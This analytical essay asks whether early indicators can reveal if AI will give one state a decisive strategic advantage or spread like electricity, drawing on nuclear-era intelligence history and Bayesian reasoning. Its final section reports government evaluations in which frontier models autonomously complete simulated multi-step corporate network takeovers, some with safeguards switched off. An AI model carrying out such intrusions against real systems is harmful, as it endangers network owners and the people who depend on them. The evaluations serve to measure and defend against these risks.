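# Why early indicators may not show whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology

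## AI as a decisive weapon and AI as a general-purpose technology

Writers on the strategic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of technology it is. Some compare it with the atomic bomb and expect that the first state or company to build a sufficiently advanced system could overpower everyone else. Others compare it with electricity, which changed factories and armies over about half a century without giving any one country control over the rest. A government would prepare very differently for each outcome, and it has to choose before it knows which to expect. The visible evidence may be much the same in both cases until little time remains to respond.

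A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts, requires a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A *general-purpose technology* is one that most of the economy uses and whose gains come slowly, through complementary investment and reorganisation. The *decisive-advantage case* is the possible future in which AI gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage. The *diffusion case* is the possible future in which AI spreads among many actors and no lead becomes decisive.

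An *indicator* is an observation, such as a test score, a chip order or a productivity figure, that an analyst uses to judge which of these cases is unfolding. It helps only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Many indicators concern *frontier models*, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date, or *compute*, the processing capacity for training and running AI models.

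### The argument for a decisive lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think comparing AI to electricity misses the danger. They class AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have both peaceful and catastrophic uses. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They regard it as more than a new weapon because a state that had it could speed up every later military invention.

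*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries widely while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. This advantage could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, or next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance itself. It might come from sensors that can detect missile submarines anywhere in the ocean, a way to find every mobile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation.

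Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the sense used here. A state with subnuclear dominance could black out a rival's cities and still be unable to dictate terms on any matter over which the rival would risk nuclear war. So even a spectacular AI-enabled cyberattack would not show whether AI is a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues present their superweapons as possibilities and do not work out the engineering of any of them.

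Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligence supplies billions of automated scientists and engineers, who compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. On that assumption, a lead of one to three years in AI would become a lead of decades in weapons.

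His best-known claim is that progress could accelerate sharply if AI systems take over improving AI. Only a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, in which case "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

The Gulf War is good evidence that a generation's lead in weapons can settle a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's lead consisted of aircraft, munitions and trained crews that had taken decades to build. The analogy does not show whether AI could produce a similar lead in a year or two, which is the point in dispute. Lawfare also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but does not refute it.

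*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same reasoning in a number of public statements and calls it the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine's central claim is that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the best system sets the pace of its own improvement, so the leader's margin grows and whoever is slightly ahead at that point stays ahead. As an example, the paper cites Anthropic's prediction in a pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This prediction is stronger than most claims in this literature, and its dates make it easier to test.

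### The argument for slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society at the speed at which people and organisations change. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They separate *invention* (new methods, such as large language models) from *innovation* (products built on those methods) and from *adoption* (someone's decision to use the product). In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and adoption comes last, when law firms are persuaded to take up the tool en masse.

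Each step has its own speed limit, so fast progress in methods need not mean fast change elsewhere. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to learn from deployment, which took decades. Narayanan notes in undated slides that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They present this as the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it, and say that their essay states a worldview and does not try to answer every counterargument.

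Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, had already carried similar reasoning over to armies. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes military power in a way that is

- broad, because it improves many functions at once, from signalling to logistics;
- partly indirect, because it raises the productivity of the industry that supplies the army;
- late.

Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout to suit. Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

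If AI followed electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its greatest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe caution that they studied only one technology, and that some evidence suggests newer general-purpose technologies yield benefits sooner.

The spread of AI would not necessarily make countries equal, either. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Ding and Dafoe quote, describes a scenario in which commercially driven AI spreads quickly to militaries around the world and first movers struggle to keep their advantage. Ding and Dafoe doubt that laggards would catch up so easily, because an army needs engineers and suppliers who know the technology, and some countries have far more of them. Rivals may copy the leader quickly, or the leader may take so long to absorb the technology that it cannot exploit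 its head start. The leader gains no decisive advantage in either case, but the gap between countries shrinks in the first and persists, with modest consequences, in the second.

### What a decisive lead requires

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two requirements for AI to give one state a decisive advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because gradual gains would give other states time to develop their own systems and keep rough parity before the leader could use its advantage. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Work on diffusion suggests a third requirement, that the leader can turn the technology into power without first spreading it through the whole economy.

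An AI system that could break into any computer on any network would not defeat the defences of a rival that keeps its nuclear command system physically disconnected from all networks. That rival could still retaliate. The leader would have a powerful tool for espionage and sabotage, but the rival would have time to build one too, and the contest would again depend on diffusion.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that superior intelligence is usually worth less than people suppose against an opponent who adapts. One reason comes from game theory. If a defender chooses at random which of two equally good mountain passes to guard, an attacker who cannot see the choice will run into the defence half the time, however clever the attacker is. His historical example is the German victory over France in 1940, which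 depended on a deception that the Allies might have spotted in time to cut off the advancing army. A superhuman planner might have found the best plan available, but it would still have been a gamble. He also points to Ukraine, where armies have answered each advance in drones with jammers and nets, and where each side first targets whatever system gives the other an edge.

This seems right about opponents with comparable equipment, but it is weaker against the future Aschenbrenner describes. Randomising does not help an army whose weapons are two generations out of date, or a defender whose every move the attacker can observe. Weisiger grants that such inventions would bring large advantages, but he relies on nuclear deterrence, assuming that nuclear weapons remain easier to hide than to find. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage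 and colleagues, James Fearon also expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive. Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner think AI might remove that protection.

**Exclusive possession.** The submarine mattered a great deal in war, but no navy kept it to itself. As Ding and Dafoe recount, the US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Even Russia, which was far behind Britain in military electrification, came closer to matching it in submarines. AI could spread faster through theft, which would end the leader's advantage. Aschenbrenner himself warned that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or the trained model itself, and begin its own acceleration from there.

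A state can pioneer a technology and still fail to convert it into military power. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat. Ten years later, at the battle of Tannenberg, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Germans could follow detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners. Russia had been first with one application, but it lacked the electrical industry to equip and train an army. A state that built a superhuman AI system but needed fifteen years to work it into its forces would be in a similar position, because its rivals could use those years to catch up.

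Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from power, or what its owner can bring about in the world. Weisiger notes that even military victory may not bring the intended political result, since the United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of force. Hendrycks and colleagues dislike the analogy between AI and electricity, but they agree that successful adoption of AI will help determine national strength.

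Aschenbrenner replies that some weapons need very little industry behind them. He suggests superhuman hacking that shuts down an opposing military, small drone swarms that threaten a country's leaders, and engineered pathogens. If any of these worked as he imagines, having the AI system might be decisive even before anyone had deployed it widely. The disagreement about conversion is therefore largely about whether any such weapon would work.

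The conditions also depend on one another, because the leader must go without a competitor for as long as conversion takes. A lead of a few months could be enough if conversion takes a few weeks, but not if it takes ten years.

### Diffusion that later becomes decisive

The indicators would be hardest to interpret in a mixed case. AI would first spread through the economy for years, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Companies would find uses for it slowly, rivals would copy each new model, and armies would use it for paperwork and logistics. Then a later system would meet all three conditions at once, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research and the leader's advantage had begun to grow.

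AI might look like a general-purpose technology at first and become a decisive weapon later, and neither camp argues much against the other's half of that scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, ask what comes after it, and answer, "We do not know." They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, so they see little use in looking further ahead, which they compare to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aschenbrenner expects large commercial effects in the years before superintelligence, including partly automated software engineering, exploding AI revenue, companies valued at $10 trillion and computing clusters that cost a trillion dollars.

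Huge investment and a dominant company are weak evidence for either view, because someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology could expect both. According to Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bubbles, winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies normally accompany a new technology.

In the mixed case, the early indicators would be accurate. Ten years of slow adoption would show a good deal about how fast organisations change, but little about a system that did not need them to. If rivals caught up after every release, so that no one kept exclusive possession, that would be better evidence for the diffusion case. Even that record would lose much of its value if the process that produced it changed, which, according to the dominance doctrine, will happen once AI does the research.

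Rivals' behaviour makes late warning even more likely. Katzke and Futerman point out that if other states can see early on that a project will end in a decisive advantage, they can threaten or attack it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on that threat. Rivals would therefore tend to stop projects that showed clear early signs, and the projects that succeeded would more often be those whose rivals noticed the signs late or did not believe them.

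How late the difference becomes visible depends partly on whether a decisive project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian applications, separate from the rest of the economy and probably too large to hide. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, take nearly the opposite view of AI in general. They argue that its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Their description fits the mixed case better. If the decisive system is the next version of a model that a company already sells to banks and law firms, the same staff produce it in the same data centres as the previous version, and an outside observer has no separate project to look for.

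## What counts as early and reliable warning

An observer who has no separate project to look for must rely on indirect signs, most of which are weak. *Warning time* is the interval between a signal that justifies action and the event it warns of. A warning is early if that interval is longer than the time needed to respond. It is reliable if the indicator behind it rarely misses a real danger and rarely raises a false alarm.

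Whether a warning is early depends on what the recipient plans to do about it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm with which a large enough quantum computer could break common encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a competition for replacements in 2015. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations would have needed many years to adopt new encryption even if it had been ready quickly. A signal two years ahead of a decisive AI system might give a government time to tighten security at a few laboratories, but it would come far too late for replacing the encryption on all its military networks.

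An analyst can usually make a warning more reliable by waiting, because evidence tends to get stronger as an event approaches. An analyst who waits for near-certainty will make few mistakes but leave little time to act on the warning.

### How far an indicator should move a forecast

The *likelihood ratio* measures how well an indicator separates the two cases. It is the probability of an observation in the decisive-advantage case divided by its probability in the diffusion case. If the ratio is 1, the observation is no help in choosing between them, however striking it may be. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a forecast:

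new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 20% for the decisive-advantage case, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. She sees three independent indicators, each with a ratio of 1.1. Their combined ratio of about 1.33 (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1) raises the odds to 0.33 and the probability to 25%. A single indicator with a ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 2.5 and the probability to 71%. She would need 25 independent indicators at 1.1 to do as much.

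Weak indicators are rarely independent. Chip orders, data-centre construction and the share prices of AI companies may all rise because investors have become more confident. An analyst who then multiplies the three likelihood ratios counts the same news three times. If the three indicators always moved together exactly, the analyst should use only one ratio, which would give a probability of 22%.

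The ratio reflects both missed warnings and false alarms. An alarm that would go off in 80% of decisive-advantage futures and 8% of diffusion futures has a ratio of 10. If it stays silent, the analyst should lower her estimate of the chance of decisive advantage from 20% to about 5%. An alarm that would go off in 55% of decisive-advantage futures and 50% of diffusion futures has a ratio of 1.1, and its silence should lower her estimate only to 18%.

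In practice nobody knows these percentages. An engineer can test a smoke detector a thousand times, but advanced AI will arrive only once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, finds that the field has no body of forecasts with known outcomes against which to check its methods. It adds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. So the ratios are judgements, and two competent analysts can assign different ones to the same event.

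### The late-warning argument

The argument that warning will come too late has four premises, and a different kind of evidence would refute each.

1. Until AI crosses some threshold, the two cases have the same visible causes. Companies spend heavily, models improve and businesses adopt them in both. A public observation that came well before the threshold and was several times more probable in one case than in the other would refute this.
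2. The most telling evidence lies in systems that developers have not released. This would be false if developers released their best models almost as soon as they had them, if outsiders routinely examined the unreleased ones, or if some indicator far from the laboratories separated the cases just as well.
3. Public measures either reach *saturation*, where the best systems score so near a test's maximum that it no longer measures progress, or they lag behind events. The counter-evidence would be a measure that still had room at the top, appeared within weeks of each advance, and predicted what the systems went on to do outside the test.
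4. Response takes longer than the time that remains. This fails if years pass between the first clear sign and a decisive lead, or if governments have prepared a response so well that they can carry it out in weeks.

The premise about response time matters most, because if governments could respond fast enough, late evidence would still be useful, whatever happened to public tests and however much the laboratories hid. Pruet and colleagues defend this premise in general terms. They think the dispute over when much more capable AI will arrive has largely narrowed to two years or ten, both very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. They are less sure about hidden evidence, and list as an open question whether AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders can observe very little. If it could, they expect traditional warning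 indicators to erode and entirely new ones to emerge.

### What both camps expect to see first

The best support for the premise about shared causes comes from people who disagree about nearly everything that happens later. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. In November 2025, three of the scenario's writers issued a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology. In the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define this as artificial general intelligence that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually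 everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

Before then, they expect AI to work mostly as a tool. When it automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so research will speed up, but not dramatically. People whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to others. Industries will hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and reorganize their work around them. All five authors expected most existing tests of AI to saturate within a few years. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

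They also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did when they wrote. This was a close call for the *AI 2027* authors, whose median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. If Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and the shared forecast both proved right, someone judging only by how the world looked would see little unusual until a year or two before strong AGI.

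The statement, published in Asterisk magazine, grew out of a two-day workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants from both camps looked for strongly held differences about the near term and found none. This suggests that many events of the next few years have a likelihood ratio close to 1, at least in the judgment of people who have thought hard about each future.

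But this is an agreement among five forecasters, and they could all be wrong. They also disagree about some indicators. The *AI 2027* authors regard some tests of research and software work as important evidence of how close AI is to automating its own development, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a high score on such tests means a system could do the job. The *AI 2027* authors add that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, which would leave a little more time for warning signs. All five called for metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, and said they were working on some together.

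### The atomic bomb as a test of the concepts

The early history of nuclear weapons includes a correct warning based on very little evidence and a warning that was missed despite a good deal of evidence.

During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing on uranium fission. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) dates the last new results to autumn 1941, while *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the silence from the end of 1940. Flerov concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb, and when colleagues and officials ignored him, he wrote to Stalin. He warned that once the West had the weapon "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of neglecting the work at home. A 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet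 bomb dates the letter to April 1942, and Shamberg dates it to mid-1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it.

The silence might have meant only that Western physicists had turned to other war work. Soviet institutes had dropped nuclear research when Germany invaded, and Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, spent months protecting ships from magnetic mines. Flerov's indicator probably had a ratio well above 1, but it was not conclusive on its own. Leonid Kvasnikov, an officer in Soviet foreign intelligence, drew the same inference from the journals and asked Soviet agents abroad to find the research centres. Agents supplied much better evidence, including a British scientific committee's report that a bomb was feasible.

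Stalin at first dismissed the intelligence as disinformation. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered scientists to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible, but the effort stayed small. By Shamberg's count, Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin made the project a high-priority industrial effort only in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

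If Flerov wrote in April 1942, he gave about three years and four months of warning. The Soviet crash programme that began in August 1945 took four years to produce a bomb, even with extensive help from spies. By the definition used here, Flerov's inference came too late for the Soviet Union to match the Americans by 1945, even if Stalin had acted on it at once. It was early enough for smaller steps, such as training a team and finding uranium.

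The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been forecasting the date for almost three years, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that its forecasts became more precise but less accurate over that time.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
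| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |

The analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test, according to Burr's (2009) edited collection of the declassified documents. The CIA's director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date in the estimates, but mid-1953, the date the analysts called most probable, was almost four years too late.

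They had received at least one signal with a very high likelihood ratio. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making extremely pure calcium, which can be used to separate uranium metal from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Steury sees no possible non-nuclear use for that much calcium of that purity. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three rail cars of it bound for a known uranium works near Moscow. The amount of calcium implied that the Soviet Union could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

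In June 1947, the CIA's analysts reported that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but objected that Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. Their reserve figures came from pre-war geological surveys and were wrong. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals that no Western analyst had direct evidence of. Anyone less certain of the geology would have taken the calcium as a reason to doubt those figures. The analysts raised them a year later. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces the resulting memorandum, which increased the expected number of Soviet bombs but left the most probable date of the first one at mid-1953.

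Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the study of surprise its standard vocabulary. *Signals* are clues that point to a particular danger, and *noise* is the irrelevant or contradictory material around them. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack of 1941, but that these became obvious only afterward. Noise also explains part of the failure of 1949. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb, while it was occupied with the Berlin blockade and the Italian election. Despite the noise, the analysts picked out the calcium as a signal and worked out what it implied, but they rejected it because they trusted another number more.

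The US Air Force did better with a system built for one purpose. Its aircraft carried filters to catch radioactive debris, and on 3 September 1949 a plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected some. This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events had caused the previous 111, so an alert by itself was poor evidence of a bomb. The system worked because a false alarm required little more than some extra flights and laboratory time, and because chemical analysis of the debris could confirm or rule out an explosion.

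The Air Force's warning was reliable, and although it came five days after the test, it was an early warning of a Soviet arsenal. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began to produce them in quantity in 1953.

AI offers few signals as clear as fission debris or tons of distilled calcium, because a decisive project may look like ordinary commerce. Analysts will therefore rely more on their prior beliefs, and in 1947 analysts let such beliefs override even a strong signal.

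### The costs of a missed warning and of a false alarm

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but governments that wait for better evidence may be unprepared for a risk that appears suddenly.

How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a timely response would avert the whole loss, it is worth making once the odds of the decisive-advantage case exceed the harm from a needless response divided by the harm from a missed warning. If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a needless response, a government should act at any probability above 10%, and the analyst who began at 20% needs no indicators. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, which she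 would pass with the one strong indicator but not with the three weak ones. If a needless response does three times as much harm as a missed warning, the threshold is 75%, and even a probability of 71% does not justify action.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for preparing now. They observe that events repeatedly overturn the plans of national security leaders, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to work out the trade-offs in advance and be ready to change strategy, whether or not those leaders expect much from AI. Despite the title, they do not ask governments to act as if the worst were certain.

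Their examples are all missed warnings, which makes the case look easier than it is. A fair list would also include dangers that officials spent heavily to prepare for but that never came. The CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb also told Washington, despite many alarming reports, that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury judges that this advice was accurate and helped restrain Western responses to provocation. If the office had assumed the worst in both cases, it would have been right about the bomb but would have wrongly expected a war.

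False alarms about AI could be harmful. Pruet and colleagues mention that a country could invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than rivals that spent more wisely. They also warn that a state that fears an opponent will soon gain an advantage may find preventive war attractive. A false alarm could therefore cause a war that a correct reading of the evidence would have avoided.

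The RAND argument therefore strongly supports modest preparations but only weakly supports drastic ones. Sarma and colleagues compare AI to a crisis over Taiwan, for which defence planners prepare without first agreeing on how likely it is. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* similarly identifies twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios, so less is wasted if a guess about the future is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues, who come from both sides of the debate, agree on independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

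Sarma and colleagues also propose explicit triggers for reconsidering longer timelines. One is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research. A trigger can save time because officials decide beforehand how they will respond. But it cannot make up for a low likelihood ratio, and a system that finished such software projects might also appear in the diffusion case. Its appearance would be a good reason to investigate further, as the Air Force did after each of its 112 alerts, but a poor reason to do anything a government could not undo.

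## How smooth progress can produce an abrupt strategic change

Steady technical progress may leave even a government that investigates every alarm less time to act than it expects. This can happen through a *threshold effect*, in which a small change in an underlying quantity produces a large change in consequences. For example, a river that rises two centimetres an hour does no damage until it tops the embankment and floods the town. People who watch only the streets get no warning, even though they could have seen the flood coming a day ahead by reading the river gauge.

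Whether a threshold makes warning late depends on whether anyone can measure the underlying quantity and knows where the threshold is. In AI, a threshold effect could arise because a task has many steps that must all succeed, because a test gives no credit for partial success, or because an attack on a nuclear-armed state fails unless it destroys almost all of its nuclear weapons.

### Tasks with many steps

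Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single failure ends the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is *p*³². The average number of steps completed is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³², which rises much more evenly as *p* increases.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
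| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% adds 3 percentage points to the chance of finishing the whole task, while raising it from 90% to 98% adds 49. Someone who recorded only finished attempts would see almost no change after the first improvement and a large jump after the second.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a task of this length called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months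 after releasing Opus 4.6, averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The average rose from 16 steps with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, which looks like ordinary progress, but the number of completed attempts rose from none to three, which looks like a new ability. Those three attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps Mythos Preview took across ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly further than a typical run of Opus 4.6. Nearly five of the six extra steps in the average came from the three completed runs.

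Pass rates on tests of single skills also changed less abruptly than completions of The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's pass rates on separate expert-level tasks as 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 finished it twice in ten attempts according to Digital Watch, and three times according to a later AISI account.

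The rise from 3 to 6 completions in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The rise is more convincing alongside another result from May, when the newer checkpoint finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

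If Opus 4.6 had an independent 95.3% chance of succeeding at each step, it would match its observed average of 16 steps, but it would also finish 22% of its attempts. For Mythos Preview, the corresponding figures are 97.6% and 46%. Both models finished less often than this, as we would expect if some of the later steps were unusually hard, though with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance.

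The steep climb in the table requires many imperfect steps to improve together. If 31 steps were certain and the last succeeded 3% of the time, the chance of finishing would again be 3%, but doubling the success rate on the hard step would only double the total. The timing would then depend on when a model learns to do that step, which is hard to predict from the average success rate on the other 31.

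AISI's runs do not show which description fits. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a test of attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack such equipment.

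Retrying failed steps matters even more. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If it can notice a failure and try once more with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the chain rises from 3% to 72% without any change to the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models submit repeated answers on five tests of mathematics, medicine, software and expert knowledge. Average scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they were not.

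Longer runs give a model more chances to try again after a mistake, but they cost more. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A developer or government could therefore cross a threshold by spending more on a model it already has, and an evaluator with a small budget would miss it.

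On a defended network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attempt. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The threshold also depends on who is attacking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) lists two standard arguments about cyber conflict, that attackers must penetrate all defences and that attackers need only one success. Both can be true. A criminal with a 3% chance of getting into any one network has a better than 95% chance of getting into at least one of a hundred similar networks. AISI puts a full-length run of Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so the hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. A state that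 has to disable one particular air-defence system cannot pick an easier target, so it needs a much more reliable model. Criminal use would probably come first, which would give some warning, but it would come first in the diffusion case too, so it would not show which case applies.

A harder range produced a sharper jump. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while its later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts those at 11 and 12 runs, and reports that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards for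 the test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The counts also don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed at the first step, the last, or somewhere in between.

### Scores that ignore partial success

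Researchers had a similar argument about language models some years earlier. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and it appears suddenly once size or training compute passes some point. In their examples, which included multi-step reasoning, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and then did much better. If abilities arrive this way, tests of current models give little warning of what later models will be able to do.

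Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring rule. Suppose that successive versions of a model get each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 50%, 70%, 90% and 99%. Their scores will match those percentages if the test gives credit for each correct digit, but will be 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90% if it accepts only a perfect answer. The same answers produce both sets of scores, with no abrupt change inside the model.

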